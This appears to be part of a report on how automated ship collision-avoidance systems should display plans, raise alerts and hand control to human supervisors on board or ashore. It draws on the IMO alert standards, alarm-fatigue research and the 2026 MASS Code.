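The same approach contributed to two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX. The aircraft had software that pushed the nose down if a sensor indicated it was climbing too steeply. The designers assumed the software was fail-safe, so the cockpit gave pilots no way to see when it was active or what it was doing, and the flight crew manual didn't mention it. When faulty sensors triggered the software, the pilots had to counteract a system they could not understand.

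The two cases differ in what the person has to do when the automation fails. A designer can hide automation if nobody will ever need to step in, but the supervisor of a collision avoidance system is there to step in. The display must at least show that the system is acting, what it is about to do, and any data it is relying on that may be wrong. How to provide the remaining information is an open question.

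### Fixed layers and information on request

Most experiments have used fixed layers, which stay on the screen throughout a trial. Supervisors learn where to look, and they see warnings without having to ask for them. But they also have to look past the reasons for a plan even when the plan is obvious.

A small study by Jose and colleagues suggests that explanations are unnecessary in simple traffic. In the first encounter, which was simple, one of the four officers paid little attention to the explanations, saying "I could look at the trajectory to understand". Another thought that explanations could shorten reaction times when several ships were involved. The officers generally rated the explanations as useful, but their answers about reacting quickly led Jose and colleagues to conclude that explanations can add to workload.

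That conclusion is tentative because the researchers asked officers for their opinions about reacting quickly but did not time them. They also warn that the display's novelty may explain some of the enthusiasm. The officers disagreed about when explanations should appear, so the researchers propose providing them on request, but leave testing that idea to later work.

On-request display suits a supervisor who already has a question. An officer who wonders why the software didn't slow down can open the comparison, read one line and close it. On-request display works badly for questions the supervisor doesn't know to ask, such as whether a camera has failed, and a passive supervisor is the least likely to open anything. The system can therefore keep its reasons for choosing one safe turn over another behind a button, but it should show any failure that could make the turn unsafe without waiting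 for a request.

The button also takes time to use, and a supervisor with 60 seconds left may reasonably decide not to spend ten of them on a menu. This is another reason to offer the explanation early, while the supervisor still has time to read it and choose something else.

### Displays that change with the situation

A third approach is for the display itself to add or remove information as the situation changes. Van de Merwe's results give some indirect support for this, because seeing the system's reasons helped navigators keep understanding it when traffic became complex. The display could show only the plan in a simple crossing and add reasons when three ships are involved.

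More direct evidence comes from inland waterway traffic management, where twenty Dutch traffic operators used three versions of a control-room display in a simulator. The first had consistent but separate windows. The second linked the windows and put related information on the same map, which improved performance. The third also changed automatically, opening an extra map at the site of an incident, highlighting alternative routes when the main one was blocked, and showing detailed forecasts when traffic became heavy. With this version, operators acted earlier on their own initiative and did better on tasks that required looking ahead.

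In that experiment, a researcher who knew the script opened the extra map by hand at the right incident, while the operators believed the software was doing it. A real system would have to recognise the incident itself, and might open the wrong map or open it too late.

On a ship, the timing of an explanation matters as much as what triggers it. If the display shows one only when traffic is complex and the deadline is close, the supervisor has more to read when there is the least time to read it. Jose and colleagues avoided this by simulating the traffic forward in five-second steps until the planner first proposed leaving the planned course or speed. Their software then prepared the explanation for that future moment, so the supervisor could read it before the ship began to turn.

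In the crossing encounter, for example, the display could show the proposed turn, the reason for it and two alternatives when 20 minutes are left. With two minutes left, it could show only the turn, the target and the passing distance. But a supervisor turning back to the ship from another task might need the fuller version at that point, so they should be able to bring it back. A display that rearranges itself can also remove a line while somebody is reading it. Keeping the plan and the sensor warnings in the same place, and changing only the explanation, would limit the disruption.

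The harder problem is that the software judges how complex the situation is from the same data it uses to plan. Suppose it detects one oncoming ship and misses two fishing boats beside it. It will classify the traffic as simple and hide the layer showing the vessels it has detected, although that layer is the supervisor's best chance of noticing the missing boats. A display that adapts to the situation should therefore show more when a sensor fails, visibility drops or radar and AIS disagree, even if the software finds only one ship to avoid.

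## When the system should call the supervisor, on board or ashore

A display informs supervisors only while they are looking at it. The officer on the bridge may be talking on the radio, and the operator ashore may be busy with another ship. Designers therefore have to decide which changes can wait until the supervisor next looks at the screen and which justify an audible interruption.

The supervisor has no time to act if the system calls too late, but frequent unnecessary calls take attention from other tasks, and supervisors learn that most calls don't matter.

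### Alarms, warnings and cautions

Module C of IMO's 2007 standard for integrated navigation systems (INS) sorts alerts into three classes by how urgently the bridge team must respond.

| Class | Meaning | Navigation example | How the system announces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Someone must act immediately | A target's CPA and TCPA are both below the limits | Flashing message, with a sound that continues until an officer acknowledges it |
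| Warning | Not dangerous yet, but could become so if nobody acts | The position receiver has failed | Flashing message, with a brief sound |
| Caution | Deserves more than routine attention | The satellites are badly placed, so the GPS position is less precise | Steady message, with no sound and nothing to acknowledge |

The names can mislead. The radar standard's "lost target alarm", for example, is only a warning in this scheme.

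An unanswered alert escalates. An unacknowledged warning becomes an alarm after 60 seconds, unless the user has set a different time. An officer can silence an alarm temporarily, but the sound starts again if nobody has acknowledged it within 30 seconds. If there is still no response, the INS passes the alarm to the bridge navigational watch alarm system, which checks that the officer on watch is present and alert. That system sounds first on the bridge and then in the crew's quarters, according to Professional Mariner's *Rise of BNWAS adds to concerns over alarm fatigue*. A control room ashore has no crew's quarters, so its designers have to choose who gets the call when the supervisor doesn't answer.

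The standard also lets an officer acknowledge most alerts from a central panel with one action, but a collision alarm must be acknowledged at the workstation that shows the traffic, so that nobody can acknowledge it without having the other ship in view. A shore centre could apply the same rule by accepting an acknowledgement only after the supervisor has opened the right ship's traffic picture. The acknowledgement would still not prove that the supervisor had assessed the traffic.

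Where practical, one situation should produce only one alert. If a GPS receiver fails, the receiver, the chart and the autopilot may each detect a problem. A single alert could name the receiver and list the affected functions, so the officer wouldn't have to work out that three alerts have the same cause.

### Limits that produce needless alarms

Suppose that 20 ships an hour pass within 5 miles of own ship, with their passing distances spread evenly over that range. A CPA limit of 2 miles would produce about eight alarms an hour, while a limit of half a mile would produce two. If only one of the 20 ships requires a manoeuvre, the wider limit gives seven needless alarms for every useful one, and an officer will soon start silencing them without looking.

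Very tight limits, however, can delay the alarm too long. In the crossing encounter used earlier, a TCPA limit of six minutes would hold off the alarm until the ships were 1.7 miles apart, too late for the early action that Rule 16 requires.

Depth alarms have the same problem. The electronic chart sounds an alarm when the ship is in water shallower than the safety contour, a depth the officer sets. Professional Mariner cites this as an alarm that users misunderstand. If a ship that needs 8 metres of water has its contour set at 30, the alarm will sound in 20 metres, where the ship is safe. The *Royal Majesty*'s depth alarm, by contrast, was set too low, at 0 metres.

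Measurements from working ships suggest that officers already get more alarms than they can use. The classification society Lloyd's Register collected data from 15 ships and 65 of their officers for its *Alarm Management in the Maritime Industry* (2024). According to The Maritime Executive's *New digital systems bring more alarm fatigue for mariners*, the research found that the frequency of bridge alarms on open-ocean passages had almost tripled over two decades (up 197%). The highest rate was 74 bridge alarms in an hour, or one every 49 seconds, when the situation already demanded much of the crew's attention.

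A follow-up, Lloyd's Register's *Effective alarm management in the maritime industry* (2026), analysed more than 40 million alarm-related events from 11 ships and concluded that most alarms had little operational value. Fewer than half of the ships met the recommended benchmark of under 30 alarms an hour, and the worst peak was 4,691 alarms in ten minutes. The data came from the ships' integrated automation systems, as Lloyd's Register's *Alarm management volume 2* explains, so they don't measure how often alarms sound on the bridge, but they do show how people respond to too many alarms. MarineLink's *Research Shows Alarm Overload is Undermining Safety at Sea* reports that crews silenced alarms without acknowledging them, or physically bypassed the alarm circuits.

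On ships with unattended engine rooms, engineers already work roughly as a navigator might on an automated ship, sleeping until the system calls. Alarms disrupted 63% of rest periods on these ships, which suggests that a navigator on call could also be woken often.

A collision avoidance system could add a new kind of needless alarm. When it detects the westbound ship in the crossing encounter, the CPA is zero and stays there until own ship turns. An ordinary CPA alarm could therefore sound even though the system has already planned a suitable turn. The INS standard calls for using information about the situation to reduce the number of high-priority alerts, so the system could mark the target silently while the plan clears it, and sound an alarm if the plan stops working or own ship fails to turn on time. An error in the plan would then also suppress the alarm. A separate CPA check, with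 tighter limits and no input from the plan, would guard against this.

### Leaving the design conditions

Every automated navigation system is designed to work within a certain range of conditions, which IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) calls the operational design domain. It covers external conditions, such as the sea area, wind and waves, as well as failures inside the system.

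The system may have difficulty warning a supervisor that it is leaving this range, because it may detect this only after others have. Software that meets an unfamiliar kind of traffic usually keeps producing plans in the same format as before. Even so, the MASS Code states that the system "should be able to detect whether its current state of operation meets the ODD" (the operational design domain).

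That works for limits the system can measure, but some changes are easier for people to recognise.

| Change | Who can detect it first | Likely notice |
|---|---|---|
| The route leaves the approved sea area | The system, from the route and position | Hours |
| Wind or waves approach their limit | The system, from measurements, or the supervisor, from a forecast | Minutes to hours |
| Visibility falls | The system, if it measures visibility, or people on ships ahead | Minutes |
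| A camera fails | The system | None |
| A sailing race crosses the route | The supervisor, from a local notice or a radio call | Possibly hours |
| Vessels move in ways the designers never considered | Possibly nobody | None |

Even a measurable limit depends on a working sensor. Salt on the lens can make the camera image hazy, so that the software reports fog that isn't there, and a faulty visibility sensor may report clear air in fog. A detector for unfamiliar conditions, like the one researchers tested on an autonomous vessel, could cover some of the changes that have no simple limit, but it can make mistakes too.

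The system and the supervisor therefore have to share the responsibility. The system should report any limit it can measure, and the supervisor should be able to see how close conditions are to each one. If the display reads "visibility 3.5 miles, limit 2", a supervisor who has just heard about thick fog ahead can act before the sensor detects it. The supervisor also needs a way to tell the system that conditions have become unsuitable, even when all its measurements are normal.

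The supervisor's response time determines how early the notice must come. If the supervisor needs six minutes, a notice three minutes before the limit is too late. For gradual changes, the system can project the trend and call early. It can't predict a sudden camera failure, so the automation must be able to keep the ship safe on its own for those six minutes. If it can do so for only one minute, somebody has to be watching already.

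A good notice answers four questions. In this invented version of the crossing encounter, the ships are 8 miles apart, shallow water prevents a turn to starboard for the next ten minutes, and fog is closing in.

| Question | Notice at 02:00 |
|---|---|
| What has changed? | Visibility 3.5 miles and falling |
| How much time is left? | 2-mile limit for automatic collision avoidance at about 02:10 |
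| What is the current plan? | Turn to 030 at 02:10 for the westbound ship |
| What happens if nobody responds? | At 02:07, slow to 6 knots and stay on 000 |

No single answer shows that the ship would begin its turn just as the software reached its limit, but together they do. If the notice said only "visibility low", the supervisor would have to find this out.

The last line matters most to a supervisor who can't respond immediately. It should describe a cautious action that the ship can complete without help. In this example, slowing to 6 knots over three minutes would take own ship about 1.8 miles astern of the westbound ship, if that ship holds its course and speed. Slowing down isn't always safe, because a ship in a narrow channel with a strong current may need speed to steer. Designers therefore have to prepare different responses for different waters.

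### Ten minutes ashore

*Sailing with a Ghost Ship* (Jung, 2017), a master's thesis on control displays for cargo ships, lists problems that earlier researchers had identified in remote supervision. They include information overload, boredom, mishaps during handovers and the need to keep readjusting to new tasks, and several can occur in one call.

Suppose the supervisor who receives the fog notice is responsible for three ships and is helping the crew of another one with an engine fault. The shore centre uses the alert timings from the INS standard. The other times are invented.

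| Time | What happens | Distance to the westbound ship |
|---|---|---|
| 02:00 | The warning makes a brief sound. The supervisor keeps talking to the other crew. | 8.0 miles |
| 02:01 | The warning becomes an alarm. The supervisor silences it without acknowledging it. | 7.7 miles |
| 02:01:30 | The alarm sounds again. The supervisor starts handing the ship with the engine fault to a colleague. | 7.6 miles |
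| 02:03 | The supervisor opens the ship in fog and acknowledges the alarm. | 7.2 miles |
| 02:06 | The supervisor understands the situation and orders the ship to slow down. | 6.3 miles |
| 02:07 | The ship would have slowed automatically. | 6.0 miles |
| 02:10 | Visibility is expected to reach the limit. | About 5.2 miles |

The supervisor acts one minute before the automatic response and four minutes before visibility is expected to reach the limit. Three of the ten minutes pass before the supervisor looks at the ship, although nobody in this example is careless. If the notice had come at 02:07, the supervisor would have opened the traffic picture just as visibility reached the limit.

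Handing the engine fault to the colleague is also risky, because the colleague needs to know what is wrong with the other ship, what the supervisor has already tried and what the crew is waiting for. If the supervisor rushes the handover to answer the fog alarm, both ships could end up with a problem. If the shore centre lets the colleague take the fog alarm instead, the supervisor can stay with the engine fault. This may be better if the colleague is free, and the system could offer it as soon as the first warning goes unanswered.

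Fog may also cover all three ships. A centre staffed for one call at a time could then receive three within a few minutes, so designers can't treat the calls as independent when they work out how many ships one person can supervise.

### Recovering situation awareness after an interruption

The three minutes the supervisor spends understanding the situation are the least certain part of this timeline. *Change detection support for supervisory controllers of highly automated systems* (Van der Kleij, Hueting and Schraagen, 2018) suggests how a display might shorten them. It reports an experiment on a different maritime task, dynamic positioning, in which a computer uses a vessel's thrusters to hold it in place, for example while it drills for oil.

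Twenty-two students who were new to the task monitored nine values, such as wind strength, thruster power and distance from the intended position. Each completed 12 scenarios of about five minutes. In half of them, the students had to stop monitoring for about two minutes to do another mentally demanding task. A loud alarm then called them back, and they had to choose one of six responses, which ranged from "OK" to detaching the vessel. In half of the scenarios, arrows marked the values that had risen or fallen significantly.

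| Condition | Correct responses | Time for a correct response | Workload (0 to 150) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interrupted, no arrows | 58% | 26.4 seconds | 78.6 |
| Interrupted, with arrows | 78% | 23.9 seconds | 67.3 |
| Not interrupted, no arrows | 80% | 14.6 seconds | 49.6 |
| Not interrupted, with arrows | 70% | Not significantly affected by the arrows | 52.7 |

The arrows made interrupted students almost as accurate as those who had watched throughout, but saved them only about 2.5 seconds, so they were still much slower. Van der Kleij and colleagues' explanation is that people have to remember what they were doing and then find out what has changed, and the arrows helped only with the second step.

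The arrows didn't help students who weren't interrupted. These students complained that the arrows distracted them and gave them more to attend to. The researchers conclude that the arrows raised their workload, but the increase was only about three points, and the researchers report no separate test of it. The evidence that the arrows helped interrupted students is stronger than the evidence that they burdened the others.

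This supports showing a summary of changes when a supervisor returns to a ship, and removing it once the supervisor has caught up. For the ship in fog, the summary could read "since 01:40: visibility down from 6 to 3.5 miles; new ship to the north-east; turn planned for 02:10". To aid memory, it could also show the supervisor's last action, such as "you approved the route past the shoal at 01:38".

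The response times don't apply to collision avoidance, because the students knew an alarm was coming, had the decision rules in front of them and only had to click a button. A supervisor who has to understand moving traffic and choose a manoeuvre will probably need much longer than 24 seconds.

Automation can reduce people's awareness of the situation even when they stay at the task. In *How Does Maritime Situation Awareness Depend on Navigation Automation and Mental Workload?*, Müller-Plath, Lehleitner and colleagues put 16 students in a simulator of a 75-metre coastal cargo ship in a Danish fjord. Each student steered one route by hand and watched an autopilot follow another. Half had a few simple extra tasks, and the other half had more and harder ones. The researchers froze the simulation three times on each route and asked the students what was happening.

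The autopilot and the heavier workload each reduced awareness, and the effects added up, so awareness was worst when busy students watched the autopilot. The students' ability to predict what would come next fell the most. The researchers tested this by asking for the distance to the next turning point and the course change there. This test may exaggerate the loss, since only a person steering by hand needs both facts.

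It is harder to dismiss the finding that students on autopilot were worse at saying how many vessels were close by, even though a tablet in front of them showed those vessels in bright red. They were slightly better at describing buildings on the shore, so they were evidently still looking around but paying less attention to the traffic.

The participants were students with no boating licence, and the autopilot only followed a route. Müller-Plath and colleagues say their earlier research found no systematic differences between students and professional seafarers, but they recommend repeating the experiment with experts. Until someone does, it is safer to assume that a supervisor may have lost track of the traffic even with it in front of them. An officer on the bridge should therefore get the same full notice as an operator ashore, including the plan and the time left.

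### What the MASS Code recommends

In May 2026, IMO adopted the MASS Code, the first international code for autonomous ships, as resolution MSC.595(111). It covers much of what a supervisor needs, though mostly in general terms.

| Subject | What the Code recommends | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Displays | Operators can understand the system's outputs, check its decisions and intervene | Which information appears without a request |
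| Alerts | If practicable, one alert per situation, with enough information to understand the consequences | How many alerts an hour are acceptable |
| System limits | An alert when a critical system "exceeds or is about to exceed" its design domain | How early "about to" is |
| Taking over | "Ample time and sufficient information" for the operator | How many minutes are ample |
| Override | Controls that are simple, independent of the automation and effective immediately | How the operator decides when to use them |
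| Remote operation | Operators know the state of the connection, which systems they can control and who has control | How the display shows this |

The Code separates general knowledge of the software from information about the present situation, much as van de Merwe does. It calls for software to be "transparent and explainable at all stages of its operational life", but this largely means that staff should understand the technology, its data sources and how its makers developed it. Training and documents can provide most of that knowledge. For live information, another provision calls for software to give operators "timely indicators of task status" so that they can check its behaviour at any time.

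If the ship can't stay within its overall operating limits, it should enter a fallback state that its designers have defined and assessed in advance. In the fog example, slowing to 6 knots could be part of that fallback. The system should raise an alert when it recognises that it needs to enter a fallback state, notify the crew and remote operators when it enters one, and raise another alert if it can't.

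Under one provision, crew and remote operators should always be ready to take over automated functions "without risk to the outcome of the task". Taken literally, this is probably impossible. The students in the dynamic positioning experiment took about ten seconds longer to respond after a two-minute interruption, even with help. No display can remove that delay completely, so the automation has to keep the ship safe while the person catches up.

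The Code's recommendations on override and on time complement each other. If the ship is turning towards danger, the supervisor must be able to stop the turn immediately. But a person can take control in one second and still need several minutes to work out what to do. A supervisor who overrides the system before understanding the traffic may cancel a turn that was needed.

For centres that supervise several ships, the Code recommends that workstations group alerts by ship and let an operator transfer one ship's alerts to another workstation. Abnormal situations that affect more than one ship should count as alarms, so fog that put two ships at risk would trigger an alarm. The Code also notes that a centre's approval to control one ship may not be enough when it adds a second, because the assumptions behind the approval may need another review.

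Only one location can have control of a ship at a time, and both the ship and the shore centre must clearly indicate which one has it. One master is responsible at any time, and may be ashore only if nobody else is aboard. On most automated ships in 2026, therefore, calling a shore supervisor doesn't replace calling the master. The Code recommends that the master receive alerts at all times, while only the operator in charge of the task can acknowledge or silence them. Other workstations may show the same alert for information.

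### From general principles to tested limits

The MASS Code is voluntary, so its provisions use "should" throughout. It applies to cargo ships and so doesn't cover the Japanese passenger ferry described earlier. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) sets out the plan for a mandatory version. IMO intended to re-establish a working group in December 2026 to prepare a trial period, which it calls an experience-building phase, and to develop the mandatory code in 2028. It expects to adopt that code by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032.

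Until then, the details depend largely on the country where the ship is registered, known as the flag state. The applicant has to agree with that country's maritime authority on the criteria for judging safety. The authority can issue the certificates itself or authorise another organisation to do so, usually a classification society such as DNV or Lloyd's Register. None of the Code's 24 chapters gives a takeover time in seconds or minutes, so one ship could give its supervisor ten minutes' notice and another only two, and both could follow the Code.

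Requiring the same notice time for all ships would probably be a mistake, since a ferry in a harbour has much less time available than a cargo ship in mid-ocean. But a flag state or classification society can require each applicant to state a notice time and prove that it is long enough. The applicant could put supervisors in a simulator, occupy them with another ship and measure how long they take to understand a call and act correctly. The notice time should cover the slow responses as well as the average. If nine supervisors need four minutes and the tenth needs eight, five minutes' notice is too short for one supervisor in ten.

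The Code already provides some of what such a test needs. It recommends involving remote operators in realistic trials before certification and assessing their expected workload. It also recommends keeping records detailed enough to reconstruct the ship's operations, including automated decisions, for at least 30 days. If operators keep the alert records for longer, they can compare real response times with the ones they assumed. If responses are slower than expected, they can lengthen the notice or reduce the number of ships per supervisor.
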